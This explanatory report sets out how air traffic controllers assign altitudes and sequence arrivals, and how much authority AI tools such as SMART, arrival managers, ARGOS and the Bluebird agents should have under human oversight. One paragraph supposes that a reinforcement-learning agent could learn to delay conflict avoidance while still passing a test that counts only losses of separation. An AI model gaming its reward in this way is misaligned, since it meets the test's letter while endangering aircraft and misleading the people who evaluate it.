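# Human oversight of the first AI systems to assign aircraft altitudes and sequence arrivals

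## How are altitudes assigned and arrivals sequenced today?

Air traffic control is the ground service that prevents collisions between aircraft and keeps traffic moving in good order. Licensed controllers watch aircraft on surveillance displays and tell pilots which altitude, heading and speed to fly. Researchers are now trying to have AI make two of the controller's decisions. One is which altitude each aircraft may occupy as it climbs, cruises and descends, and the other is the order and spacing in which aircraft reach the runway, known as arrival sequencing. Such systems already control simulated traffic. Before they control real traffic, someone has to decide what human supervision they need, and that depends on how people do the work now.

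The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) reported that machines already did nearly all the sensing and display of aircraft positions, while resolving conflicts between aircraft was still largely the controller's job. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes control as still a manual task, in which tools flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths but controllers choose what to do. Some arrival-planning tools go further and propose a landing order. Several of the paper's researchers work for NATS, the UK's main air navigation service provider.

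### Who decides what

Air navigation service providers divide airspace into sectors, and one controller or a small team handles each. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, a sector may cover a few cubic miles beside a busy airport or more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. Its *Team Position Responsibilities* describes how a sector team shares the work. A radar controller talks to the pilots and issues most of the instructions. A radar associate, often called the planner, phones neighbouring sectors to agree how flights will enter and leave, and looks further ahead for problems. Both job descriptions list "Ensure separation" first, and the FAA holds the whole team responsible for the sector. The planner therefore already provides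 a second check on the radar controller's decisions, although in quiet periods one person may do all the work.

When the crew of a medium-sized jet flying west at flight level 300, about 30,000 feet, wants to cruise at flight level 360, the en-route controller decides whether the jet may climb. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air Traffic Services* (2025), a flight normally gets the cruising level in its flight plan, or the nearest suitable vacant one. An aircraft already at a level normally has priority over one asking for it. In the busiest band of cruising levels, westbound flights use even levels such as 340 and 360 and eastbound flights use odd ones, so head-on traffic is normally at least 1,000 feet above or below.

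Near the destination, the en-route controller starts the jet's descent and passes it to an approach controller, who merges streams of aircraft from several directions into one line for the runway. The approach controller assigns headings to lengthen some aircraft's paths and speeds to slow others. If more aircraft arrive than the runway can take, some circle at a holding point, and each crew receives an expected approach time. Controllers calculate these times from the landing rate and revise them as conditions change. Finally, a tower controller clears the jet to land.

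A shift supervisor oversees these people and runs the room, but does not normally choose altitudes for individual flights. *Radar Branch Chief*, a US Navy training text, describes a radar supervisor who is on duty throughout operating hours and is answerable for the watch team's efficiency. Supervisors can also rearrange a facility's radio and telephone links. The National Research Council cited a survey in which 28 of 58 controllers recalled being surprised by a change that someone elsewhere had made to their communications system. They found out only when they tried to do something and it failed. The survey is modest evidence, since it covered one system in the 1990s, but any arrangement that shares control has the same problem, because a person can be responsible for equipment without knowing its current state.

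### Clearances, readback and handover

A clearance is an instruction or permission that a controller gives a pilot, for example to climb to a stated altitude. It identifies the aircraft, the point to which the clearance applies and the levels to fly, and includes a route and other instructions when needed.

Controllers give most clearances by voice radio. The CAA's *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances* requires the crew to read back every instruction about level, heading or speed, and the controller to listen to the readback and correct any mistake at once. Controllers can also send clearances as text, through a system called controller–pilot data link communications. Pilots then need not repeat the message aloud unless the service provider asks them to. Text removes the risk of mishearing, but without a spoken readback the controller doesn't hear the instruction a second time. Many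 aircraft also transmit the altitude that the crew has selected on the autopilot panel, so a controller can compare it with the altitude in the clearance.

All these checks guard against miscommunication. If the controller meant flight level 330 and the pilot heard 350, readback should expose the error. A correct readback won't reveal that the controller chose 350 when 330 was the safe level, because it confirms only that the pilot heard the instruction correctly.

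A clearance can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. Each amended clearance cancels the one before, including any restriction that the controller does not repeat. In the CAA's example, a departing aircraft is on a published route whose height limits keep it clear of traffic on another route, and the instruction "Climb now FL120" cancels those limits. The instruction sounds routine, and anyone checking it has to remember the limits it cancelled.

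Before a flight crosses into the next sector, the two teams agree where it will cross and at what altitude. Responsibility for the flight and radio contact with the pilot may pass to the receiving team at different times. If the receiving team is already talking to the pilot, it must not change the clearance before the aircraft reaches the agreed transfer point unless the transferring team approves. Neighbouring teams can also agree standing terms for routine transfers, including a minimum spacing. *Amendment No. 9 to the Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2020), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common procedures for its member states, allows the receiving controller to end such an arrangement at any time, normally with some notice. An altitude that looks ideal inside one sector can break an agreement with the next, so the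 person or system assigning it needs to know the agreement as well as the situation in the sector.

### Separation minima and ensured separation

A separation minimum is the least distance allowed between two aircraft. ICAO sets the horizontal minimum at 5 nautical miles (NM) wherever controllers use radar or similar surveillance. A national authority may reduce this to 3 NM where the equipment is good enough, as is common near airports. In the last 10 NM before the runway, the minimum may drop to 2.5 NM if, among other conditions, braking is good and landing aircraft take an average of no more than 50 seconds to clear the runway. The FAA's *Radar Separation* gives similar minimums for the US, with 5 miles for most en-route traffic and 3 miles for approach controllers working within 40 miles of a single radar antenna.

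UK controllers keep ordinary airliners 1,000 feet apart vertically up to flight level 290 and 2,000 feet apart above it. Between flight levels 290 and 410, 1,000 feet is still enough if both aircraft are approved for the closer spacing, as the examples below assume. Two aircraft need either vertical or horizontal separation, not both, so they may cross directly over each other with 1,000 feet between them or fly at the same level 5 NM apart.

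Good controllers do more than maintain the minimum separation. Carvell and colleagues explain that NATS teaches trainees to arrange traffic so that aircraft will stay separated even if the controller gives no further instructions. This is called ensured separation, and the jet at flight level 300 illustrates it.

Suppose another aircraft is flying level at 340 on a crossing track, and the two will come within 5 NM of each other in four minutes. The controller could clear the jet straight to 360. At 1,500 feet a minute, it would pass 350, 1,000 feet above the other aircraft, after three minutes and 20 seconds, with 40 seconds to spare. But if the jet is heavy, or the air is warm, and it climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute, it will be at exactly 340 after four minutes, level with the other aircraft just as they come within 5 NM. The safety of the clearance depends on a forecast of the climb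 rate, so someone has to watch the climb and, if it is slow, stop the jet at 330 before the third minute is up.

The alternative is to clear the jet only to 330. It then levels off 1,000 feet below the crossing traffic, whatever its climb rate, and the two aircraft pass safely even if the radio fails or the controller is busy. Once they have passed, the controller clears the jet to 360. This interrupts the climb and requires a second transmission. When those drawbacks are unacceptable, the controller can first turn the other aircraft to pass behind the jet, or set a minimum climb rate, although that still depends on the crew achieving it.

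A person supervising a machine can check the first clearance only by forecasting two flight paths, and must then keep watching. The second is much easier to check, because the supervisor only has to look at two numbers. It still relies on the pilot levelling off as cleared, which is why the pilot's readback and the selected altitude transmitted by the aircraft matter.

### The landing order

Near the runway, another hazard, wake turbulence, sets the spacing between aircraft. Wake turbulence is the pair of spinning air masses that every aircraft in flight trails from its wing tips. According to El Khoury's *ICAO Wake Turbulence Groups*, these sink at about 300 to 500 feet a minute and can roll a following aircraft, in severe cases by more than 30 degrees. Heavier aircraft produce stronger wakes, so controllers leave more room behind them. The necessary gap depends on both the leading and the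 following aircraft.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, classes most aircraft of 136,000 kilograms or more as heavy and those between 7,000 and 136,000 kilograms as medium. The very largest types have their own class. In ICAO's standard table of wake turbulence separations, a medium aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles (NM) behind a heavy one, and a heavy aircraft at least 4 NM behind another heavy. The table has no wake minimum for either class behind a medium aircraft, so the ordinary radar minimum applies, which is 3 NM here.

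Now let two heavy and two medium aircraft approach one runway, all at a steady 140 knots over the ground. At that speed 1 NM takes about 26 seconds. There are six possible orders, with H for heavy and M for medium:

| Landing order | Gaps (NM) | Total (NM) | First to last (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H M H M | 5 + 3 + 5 | 13 | 334 |
| H H M M | 4 + 5 + 3 | 12 | 309 |
| M H H M | 3 + 4 + 5 | 12 | 309 |
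| H M M H | 5 + 3 + 3 | 11 | 283 |
| M H M H | 3 + 5 + 3 | 11 | 283 |
| M M H H | 3 + 3 + 4 | 10 | 257 |

With the same aircraft and safety rules, the best arrival order saves 77 seconds over the worst because no medium aircraft follows a heavy one.

The saving depends heavily on the local minimum. If the authority has not approved 3 NM, every gap is the default 5 NM and all six orders take 386 seconds. The seven wake groups that ICAO introduced in 2020 also shrink the saving. They allow 4 NM for an Airbus A320 behind an A330 and 3 NM for one A330 behind another. With two of each type, and 3 NM for the remaining pairs, the worst order takes 283 seconds and the best 231. A sequencing system therefore has to use the scheme in force at its airport on the day.

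The table simplifies real arrivals. If the aircraft approach in the order H M H M, the best order makes the leading heavy wait 154 seconds after the first landing, so the controller has to slow it or send it on a longer route. Each change of order requires more instructions from the controller. Aircraft also slow down at different points on the approach, which closes up the gaps between them, so controllers add a margin to the minimum spacing.

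UK controllers also give first priority to an aircraft in an emergency. A pilot who reports "minimum fuel" gets only information about the expected delay. To get priority, the pilot must declare a fuel emergency with a "Mayday" call. A system that mistook a "minimum fuel" report for a fuel emergency would reorder arrivals unnecessarily. The reverse mistake would be far worse, because an aircraft in an emergency would not get priority.

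### The last two defences

If planning and monitoring both fail, two automatic systems remain. The first, short-term conflict alert, runs on the ground. It uses surveillance data on the positions, altitudes and speeds of aircraft to project their paths, typically up to two minutes ahead, and flashes a warning on the controller's display if two aircraft look set to come too close. It does not instruct the pilots, so the controller has to understand the warning, choose a remedy and transmit it, and the crew has to respond.

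Making these alerts look further ahead gives more time to respond but causes more false alarms. A jet climbing to flight level 330 beneath traffic at 340 is safe, but a simple projection of its climb passes through 340. Some systems reduce this problem by using the cleared level or the altitude the crew has selected.

A warning may also come too late to help. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Scientific American reports that controllers in the tower had warnings on their screens at least 20 seconds beforehand and tried to alert both aircraft.

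The other system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is carried on the aircraft. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radio units that report identity and altitude, and uses the replies to estimate the time until closest approach. Depending on altitude, it typically warns the crew of nearby traffic 20 to 48 seconds before that point, then orders a climb or descent 15 to 35 seconds before it. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Crews follow the order even when it conflicts with a controller's clearance.

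TCAS works independently of the controller and the computers on the ground, so it can catch an error that came from either. But it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it gives no climb or descent orders close to the ground, where the Washington collision happened. James Kuchar of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory told Scientific American that it is "extremely successful but also very rigid" and tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together. Its successor, ACAS X, is meant to reduce those alarms.

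### Two tasks, two kinds of error

Both defences take from seconds to a couple of minutes to work, and the effects of a wrong altitude develop just as quickly. A jet climbing at 1,500 feet a minute uses up 1,000 feet of vertical separation in 40 seconds. Two airliners approaching head-on, each at 480 knots, close a 5 NM gap in about 19 seconds. A supervisor who misses a bad altitude clearance when it goes out may have a minute or two to notice the result, work out a fix and get it to a pilot.

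A poor landing order usually gives the controller more time to respond. An aircraft flying 20 knots faster than the one ahead takes three minutes to close 1 NM, and the controller can slow it or turn it away. The first signs of trouble tend to be more instructions, longer flight paths and late changes to the order. Late changes also turn a bad sequence into a safety problem, because each one requires a busy controller to issue new headings, speeds and altitudes to aircraft that are already close together.

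## How far has AI got in this work?

By December 2026, AI was in daily use for planning how many flights go where and when. Other tools suggested a landing order or a better altitude, which a controller could then turn into a clearance. Programs that chose altitudes and headings themselves still controlled only simulated aircraft. News reports tend to group these uses together, although the possible harm differs greatly. A poor traffic plan may give a controller a difficult hour, while a wrong clearance can put two aircraft at the same altitude within minutes.

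Supervision therefore depends on what a system decides, whether its behaviour comes from data or from rules that engineers wrote, and who handles its output before it reaches the aircraft.

### Flow planning in the United States

The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), a press release of 22 June, announced a contract with the software company Air Space Intelligence for two linked systems. The first, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), is to become the main system at the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which balances traffic against capacity across the country. FMDS combines flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions to estimate where traffic will exceed what the airspace or airports can handle. Managers can then adjust schedules and flight paths, such as by adding local detours around severe weather.

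The second, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is an enhancement within FMDS that works mainly before departure, when changing a flight costs least. If a sector can accept 15 flights in a quarter of an hour but airlines have scheduled 19 through it, planners have to delay or reroute four. When they discover the problem late, some of the 19 may already be taxiing or in the air. SMART is meant to reveal it hours or days ahead, while there are still several ways to solve it.

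The FAA began limited use of SMART on 21 September 2026, with flights at the three main airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Pope (2026) reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* that specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the software's output and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton. The command centre passes them to the facilities that run the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act.

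On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres, and published the first results. SMART had played a part in rerouting 180 flights, with an average saving per flight of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). In total, that is 30 hours of flying or waiting and about 14,000 gallons. SMART had helped reroute fewer than four flights a day over the 50 days since its launch.

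These are the FAA's own figures, and they measure efficiency. They don't show how often a recommendation was poor, how often local managers turned one down, or whether any reroute left a sector busier than planned. The savings also have to be estimated, because nobody can directly observe the flight that would otherwise have taken place.

On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend the Washington rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, staff training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART had to meet before going nationwide. Ryan notes that the November announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. If the 90-day evaluation began with the launch, the FAA announced the expansion on day 50.

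### Why a flow plan does not separate aircraft

SMART can change the routes and departure times of real flights through people who act on its output, but it does not keep those flights apart. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the system a "planning layer" and leaves separation to controllers. Two of the companies then working on the project, Thales and Air Space Intelligence, told Ogozalek and Pawlyk that the software would not take over the second-by-second decisions that keep flights safe (*How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, 2026).

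A plan made an hour ahead can establish that 15 aircraft will be in a sector at about five o'clock, but not that a particular pair will pass safely. An airliner at 480 knots covers 8 NM in a minute, so a position prediction accurate to within one minute, which is very good for counting flights, can still be wrong by more than the 5 NM separation minimum. Whether the pair passes safely depends on a late pushback, a headwind or a slow climb that nobody knows about yet, so a controller has to work from the aircraft's actual positions.

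Flow planning still affects safety indirectly, through workload. If the forecast is wrong and 19 flights turn up after all, the controller has less time to check each one. A controller supervising an AI would also have less time, so a mistake in the planning software could weaken supervision of a different system.

The FAA's fact sheet attributes SMART's predictions to AI without specifying which parts learned from data and which follow written rules. That omission is tolerable for a planning tool with several human reviewers, but it would matter much more in a system that issued clearances.

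### Software that proposes a landing order

Computers have helped sequence arrivals for much longer. An arrival manager is a program that predicts when each aircraft could reach the runway, proposes an order and gives each flight a landing time. The FAA's related tool, Time Based Flow Management, sets times for aircraft to cross points on the way to an airport. The FAA's *Community Engagement* page for Washington lists it among the methods used in a redesign of the area's airspace that finished in 2015.

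Most arrival managers use conventional optimisation, which means that engineers write down the spacing rules and the goal, and the program searches for an order that meets them. The core calculation is short. The program starts with the earliest time at which each aircraft could land. For a given order, the first aircraft lands at its earliest time. Every later one lands at its own earliest time or at the previous landing time plus the required gap, whichever is later:

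landing time = max(earliest time, previous landing time + required gap)

This example again uses two heavy and two medium aircraft at 140 knots, with the same wake spacing. A medium aircraft must land at least 129 seconds after a heavy one, and either type must land at least 77 seconds after a medium one. This time the aircraft arrive a minute apart: heavy A could land at 0 seconds, medium B at 60, heavy C at 120 and medium D at 180. The table compares first come, first served with an order that swaps the last two.

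| Aircraft | Earliest landing (seconds) | Landing in order A B C D | Delay | Landing in order A B D C | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, heavy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, medium | 60 | 129 | 69 | 129 | 69 |
| C, heavy | 120 | 206 | 86 | 283 | 163 |
| D, medium | 180 | 334 | 154 | 206 | 26 |
| Total delay | | | 309 | | 257 |

The swap cuts total delay by about 51 seconds (the table rounds each figure), and the last aircraft lands 51 seconds sooner. Of the 24 possible orders, this one has the least total delay and the earliest final landing. When arrival times did not matter, the order that packed the four aircraft most tightly put both medium aircraft first. That order now produces 497 seconds of delay because heavy A has to wait for D to arrive.

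The swap makes aircraft C wait 77 seconds longer so that D can land 129 seconds earlier. Whether that is acceptable depends on the goal somebody wrote into the program. A program designed to minimise total delay will always make the swap, but one designed to keep the longest wait short will not, because the swap raises the longest wait from 154 to 163 seconds. A controller may also refuse the swap, for example because C has already been holding or because it would need several extra instructions in a crowded approach.

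The controller also has to decide how to meet the proposed time. If C has to lose 163 seconds, the controller can slow the aircraft, lengthen its path or put it in a hold, and must keep it separated from other traffic throughout. An arrival manager thus does much of the sequencing but leaves almost all of the execution to controllers.

### AI forecasts and altitudes over the Atlantic

Operation Blue Skies, a £5 million, 30-month British programme, comes closer to the other decision, the choice of altitude. It aims to reduce the warming caused by contrails, the trails of ice cloud that form behind jets in cold, humid air. Persistent contrails trap outgoing heat, and an aircraft can avoid the air where they form by flying higher or lower. Google is developing AI models that predict where these contrails will form.

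According to the UK's Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), which helps to run the government funding, the trials will take place in Shanwick, the eastern half of the North Atlantic corridor, where NATS provides air traffic control. The partners plan about 20 to 40 test days in each of the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28, only when traffic is lighter. That is about a sixth to a third of the days between November and February, when the warming is concentrated.

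The altitude changes will be minor and pass through standard air traffic control channels. NATS is responsible for airspace operations during the trial and for coordinating with controllers and training them. It also carries out the safety assessment. In Shanwick, AirNav Ireland handles the voice radio service for NATS, so a spoken instruction may pass through a second organisation before it reaches the crew. Google makes the predictions and uses satellite images to check the results.

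The announcement does not specify who decides if the forecast favours one level and the controller or crew prefers another. In ordinary practice, a flight under air traffic control needs a clearance to change level, and a controller should not give one unless the new level is free. This suggests that the AI would supply a reason to move the aircraft and the controller would decide whether the move is safe.

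This arrangement limits the harm a bad prediction can do. If the model is wrong about the humidity at flight level 340, the airline may burn extra fuel for nothing, or the aircraft may leave a contrail anyway. Two aircraft come too close only if the controller also misses the conflict. The trial adds altitude changes, though, and for each one the controller has to check a clearance and listen to a readback. Its results could show how well controllers handle such requests in light traffic, but not whether an AI can choose altitudes that keep aircraft separated, because the contrail models don't attempt that.

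### ARGOS at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation that coordinates air traffic management, runs a centre at Maastricht that controls high-altitude traffic over part of north-west Europe. The centre plans to automate more of the controller's work than any of the systems above do. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a next-generation control system that would show the controller a set of solutions to a conflict between aircraft and propose the best one. Under certain conditions, such as night traffic, ARGOS would carry out the solution by itself.

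In the earlier example, a jet is climbing from flight level 300 towards 360 with traffic crossing at 340. According to the factsheet, existing aids at Maastricht only detect the conflict. ARGOS in its simplest form would also display options for resolving it, such as stopping the climb at 330 or turning one of the aircraft. Showing only the top-ranked option would change the controller's job, since approving one answer takes less effort than comparing four. At night, the system might send the instruction without anyone choosing it.

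The undated factsheet presents ARGOS as a vision and describes its functions in the future tense. It is good evidence of what the Maastricht centre wants to build, but it does not show that any of these functions has been used on live traffic. It therefore does not support citing ARGOS as an operational precedent for autonomous clearances.

Like Operation Blue Skies, ARGOS would begin with quiet traffic. Fewer aircraft mean fewer conflicts and usually more free levels to move an aircraft to if something goes wrong. For the same reason, a night of faultless operation is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a busy afternoon.

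### Agents that control simulated traffic

The most direct attempts to automate the controller's choice come from Project Bluebird, a British research partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its software agents give clearances to simulated aircraft in a digital twin, a simulator built from real airspace and flight data that reproduces how traffic behaves. Carvell and colleagues had instructors assess agents in the kind of simulator exercise that trainee controllers take.

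Hawk chooses clearances by following rules, Falcon uses optimisation, and another agent learned through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The climbing jet shows how these methods differ in practice. The rules and numbers below illustrate each method and are not taken from the agents' code.

A rule-based agent works through conditions that people wrote in advance. It might project both flight paths, test whether a direct climb to 360 keeps the minimum separation with some margin, and, if it doesn't, clear the jet to 330, the highest level at least 1,000 feet below the crossing traffic. An engineer can find the rule that produced this answer, and the same inputs will produce it again. The agent can fail in situations that the rules leave out. If it has no rule for height limits on a departure route, it could cancel them with a plain "climb" instruction, just as a human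 controller can.

An optimiser compares possible plans by giving each one penalty points and choosing the plan with the lowest total. Suppose its designers assign 1 point to each radio transmission, 2 to an interrupted climb and 1,000 to a loss of separation. Stopping the jet at flight level 330 and continuing later then scores 4 points, for two transmissions and the interruption. The direct climb needs one transmission, but it is safe only if the jet climbs at 1,250 feet a minute or more, so that it gets from 300 to 350 in the four minutes available. If there is a 5% chance that it climbs more slowly, the direct climb scores 1 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 51 points, and the optimiser stops the jet at 330.

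Now suppose the forecasting model underestimates the risk and puts the chance of a slow climb at 0.2%. The direct climb then appears to carry a penalty of 3 points, and the optimiser selects it. The clearance is bad even though the search worked perfectly. With these penalties, the choice changes at a probability of 0.3%, and a controller can't judge so fine a difference by looking at the screen. The example also shows how a single system can combine written rules with learning, since engineers may write the penalties by hand while a model trained on past flights forecasts the climb.

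A reinforcement-learning agent has no list of plans to compare in this way. During training it tries instructions in the simulator and receives a numerical reward after each step, perhaps positive for progress towards the requested level and strongly negative for a loss of separation. The training process then adjusts the agent so that it tends to choose instructions with a higher total reward. In the standard formulation that total is

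r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The choice of γ can affect how early an agent acts to avoid a conflict. If the agent acts every six seconds, a conflict four minutes away is 40 steps ahead. With γ at 0.99, a penalty 40 steps ahead keeps about 67% of its weight. With γ at 0.95 it keeps only 13%, so the agent gains much less by avoiding the conflict early and may learn to leave it until the last moment. Such an agent could pass a test that counts only losses of separation and still fall short of the ensured separation that NATS instructors teach.

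Training spreads this behaviour across the many numerical settings of a neural network, so engineers can't point to a single line that explains why the jet should stop at flight level 330. If they freeze the network after training, it can give the same answer to the same traffic every time. But they have to find out what it will do mostly by running it, and they can't run it on every combination of aircraft, weather and faults that might occur in a sector.

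A further agent, the "future capabilities" agent of 2026, has the same standing as the other three: its clearances go to simulated aircraft.

### Do any of these systems make the controller's decisions?

In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues wrote that no operational system automates controllers' decisions. That statement can look outdated, because SMART started eight months later, or wrong, because arrival managers had already been proposing landing orders for years. The following table shows what each system chooses and how that choice reaches an aircraft.

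| System | What it chooses | How it chooses | How the choice reaches real aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART and FMDS | Flights to reroute or retime | AI for SMART, exact methods unspecified | Planners and local managers approve it; controllers separate the flights |
| Arrival managers | Landing order and times | Mostly written rules and optimisation | Controllers turn it into instructions |
| Operation Blue Skies | Altitudes likely to avoid contrails | AI forecasts | Through standard control channels, on test days |
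| ARGOS, as planned | Solutions to conflicts | Unspecified in the factsheet | Through the controller, or directly in some conditions |
| Hawk | Clearances | Written rules | It does not |
| Falcon | Clearances | Optimisation | It does not |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | Clearances | Training by trial and error | It does not |

The statement holds if a controller's decision means choosing a clearance and issuing it, because no tool in service does both. TCAS gives crews orders without a controller's approval, but it is only a last-moment defence and does not manage a sector. The statement would become false the first night ARGOS carried out a solution by itself.

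A looser meaning of "decision" makes the claim harder to defend. If an approach controller follows the order proposed by the arrival manager software in 98 cases out of 100, the controller has formally decided all 100, but the software may have settled nearly all of them. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the controller checked each proposal and agreed or had stopped checking.

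## How much authority should the AI have at first?

The clearest measure of an AI's authority is what happens when the controller does nothing. The aircraft keeps its current clearance if the software can only advise, but receives a new one if the software can act by itself. Several arrangements lie between these two, and each gives the controller a different job.

### From advice to delegated flights

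In advice mode, the AI proposes, and the controller decides and issues the clearance. In approval mode, the AI also prepares the message, which goes out only if the controller accepts it. In veto mode, the message goes out unless the controller stops it. The AI handles a delegated flight by itself while a controller supervises.

Europe's aviation regulator uses a similar scale for all of aviation, which it describes in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). At level 1, AI supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions. At level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. At level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time, and the user may be absent or what EASA calls "remotely present".

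Each level has two halves. At 1A the AI helps with information, and at 1B it helps with decisions. At 2A the person directs each decision, while at 2B the AI decides and the person supervises. At 3A a person is ready to step in when the system raises an alert, and at 3B nobody supervises. Applying these levels to air traffic control takes some interpretation, especially for delegated flights.

The table shows two decisions from earlier examples across the whole range of AI authority. In the first, the pilot of a jet at flight level 300 wants to climb to 360, with traffic crossing at 340. In the second, four arrivals (heavy A, medium B, heavy C and medium D) would land with less total delay if D went ahead of C.

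| Arrangement | The climbing jet | The four arrivals | If the controller does nothing | Closest EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | AI flags the conflict at 340 | AI predicts landing times | No clearance goes out | 1A |
| Advice | AI proposes 330, then 360 | AI proposes A B D C; controller works out speeds and headings | No clearance goes out | 1B |
| Approval mode | AI prepares "climb to 330"; one click sends it | AI prepares the order and the instructions; controller accepts them | No clearance goes out | 2A |
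| Veto mode | AI sends the climb after, say, 15 seconds | AI sends the instructions after the same delay | Clearances go out | 2B |
| Delegated, controller watching | AI sends 330 and later 360 | AI swaps C and D, if it controls both | Clearances go out | 2B |
| Delegated, controller on call | The same, with an alert if the AI meets trouble | The same | Clearances go out | 3A |
| No supervision | AI handles the climb alone | AI runs the arrivals alone | Clearances go out | 3B |

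Going from advice to approval mode removes a check. A controller who has to say or type "flight level 330" must at least notice the number, but one who only has to click can approve it without noticing. For arrivals, the risk depends heavily on how many instructions one click approves. Moving D ahead of C takes several speed and heading instructions, and a controller who accepts them all at once may never look at each one.

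SESAR JU, the public–private partnership that coordinates European air traffic research, numbers its levels differently. At level 2 of its *Automation roadmap*, the person is a "director" who has the final say over the machine's proposed solution. At level 3 the person becomes a supervisor, who can decide which aircraft the automation guides. At level 4 the system runs by itself within set limits and proposes a return to a lower level when it risks leaving them. The roadmap's targets are level 2 across Europe by 2035 and level 4 in some phases of flight by 2045, which puts something like approval mode a decade ahead of wide delegation.

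### The case for starting with advice

A controller who works out the jet's climb has looked at the crossing traffic, judged the climb rate and remembered what the next sector expects. If the crossing aircraft then asks to descend, the controller knows at once that the jet is underneath. Controllers call this knowledge "the picture", and making decisions is a large part of how they maintain it.

Research gives this argument some support. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from Delft University of Technology, cites evidence that people notice changes better when they make them themselves. It also cites a 2016 air traffic study by Martin and colleagues, in which full automation produced worse overall performance than an intermediate level involving both the human and the machine.

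If the AI only advises, one controller also remains responsible for every pair of aircraft in the sector. When the jet and the crossing aircraft are in conflict, nobody has to work out whether the controller or the AI should act. If the AI fails, the controller loses some help but is still handling all the traffic.

Victor5, a digital assistant from the company DataBeacon, illustrates a cautious way to start. According to SafeTeam's *Human factors design principles for an en-route digital assistant* (2023), it would suggest solutions to the planning controller before a conflict became urgent, using a screen separate from the main control display. The planner could reject a suggestion without time pressure, and the radar controller's equipment and procedures would stay the same. The developer wrote this account, which describes the design but does not establish how well it works.

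Advice can still make controllers less aware of the traffic. De Rooij cites a 2017 study by Mercer and colleagues in which automating only conflict detection reduced controllers' awareness and led them to less efficient solutions. One remedy in the dissertation is for the controller to study the traffic and choose a solution first, with the software responding only if it has a clearly better alternative. For example, the controller might enter a turn for the crossing aircraft, and the software might suggest stopping the jet at 330 instead to reduce delay.

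Another option is to show controllers the conflict-free choices and let them decide. Since 2024, a display at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre has shown which combinations of altitude and heading stay free of conflict for the next eight minutes, without selecting one.

### What controllers and governments want

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), which represents controllers worldwide, circulated draft guidance to its members for comment in its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024). The draft objects to plans that move controllers "from a control position into a monitoring or managing position." It argues that controllers should keep an active role and that the aim should be technology that makes them smarter, rather than smarter technology.

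That principle counts most against veto mode, in which the controller watches the machine's decisions and acts only to stop one. It counts less against delegated flights, because a controller who hands over some flights can remain fully active on the rest. But the draft also calls for people and technology to work as one joint system, which fits poorly with strictly dividing the traffic between them.

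The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a firmer position on authority. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as saying of AI in civil aviation that "human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority". Taken literally, this would allow only advice and approval mode.

The US government has described a modest start. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told an industry dinner in September 2026 that AI would give controllers information, for example about routes around bad weather, and would be "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan (2026), *Duffy*). When CBS News asked whether AI would manage the airspace instead of a controller, he answered "hell no" (*Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*). These are a politician's remarks and set no technical limit. They rule out replacing controllers but leave open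 whether a controller could one day hand a single quiet flight to the software.

### The case for delegating simple flights

Supporters of early delegation argue that having the controller approve every AI clearance saves little work, because checking a proposal properly still means looking at the same traffic and making much the same forecast. De Rooij compares this to on-the-job training, where an experienced controller sits beside a trainee and monitors every action.

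In one of the dissertation's simulator experiments, a controller and an automated system together issued about 114 clearances in 20 minutes, or one every 10.5 seconds. If a proper check takes 15 seconds (an assumed figure), one person could not check them all. However, the simulated airspace was unusually large, and four teams had worked it on the day the traffic data came from. If four approvers shared the clearances equally, each would receive one about every 42 seconds and spend roughly a third of their time checking them.

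Approval mode is feasible at ordinary traffic levels, but the time it saves depends on how carefully the controller checks. If the controller would need 20 seconds to find a solution unaided, a 15-second check saves five seconds and a three-second glance saves 17. Most of the possible saving comes from checking less, which is why approval can turn into habit. EASA similarly warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

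Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* compares two paths to full automation. Path A gradually automates more functions for all traffic. It begins with tools that help people decide faster, then passes through a stage in which machines make most decisions and people monitor them. Maastricht chose Path B, which aims to skip the monitoring stage by fully automating a limited set of simple situations early and then expanding that set.

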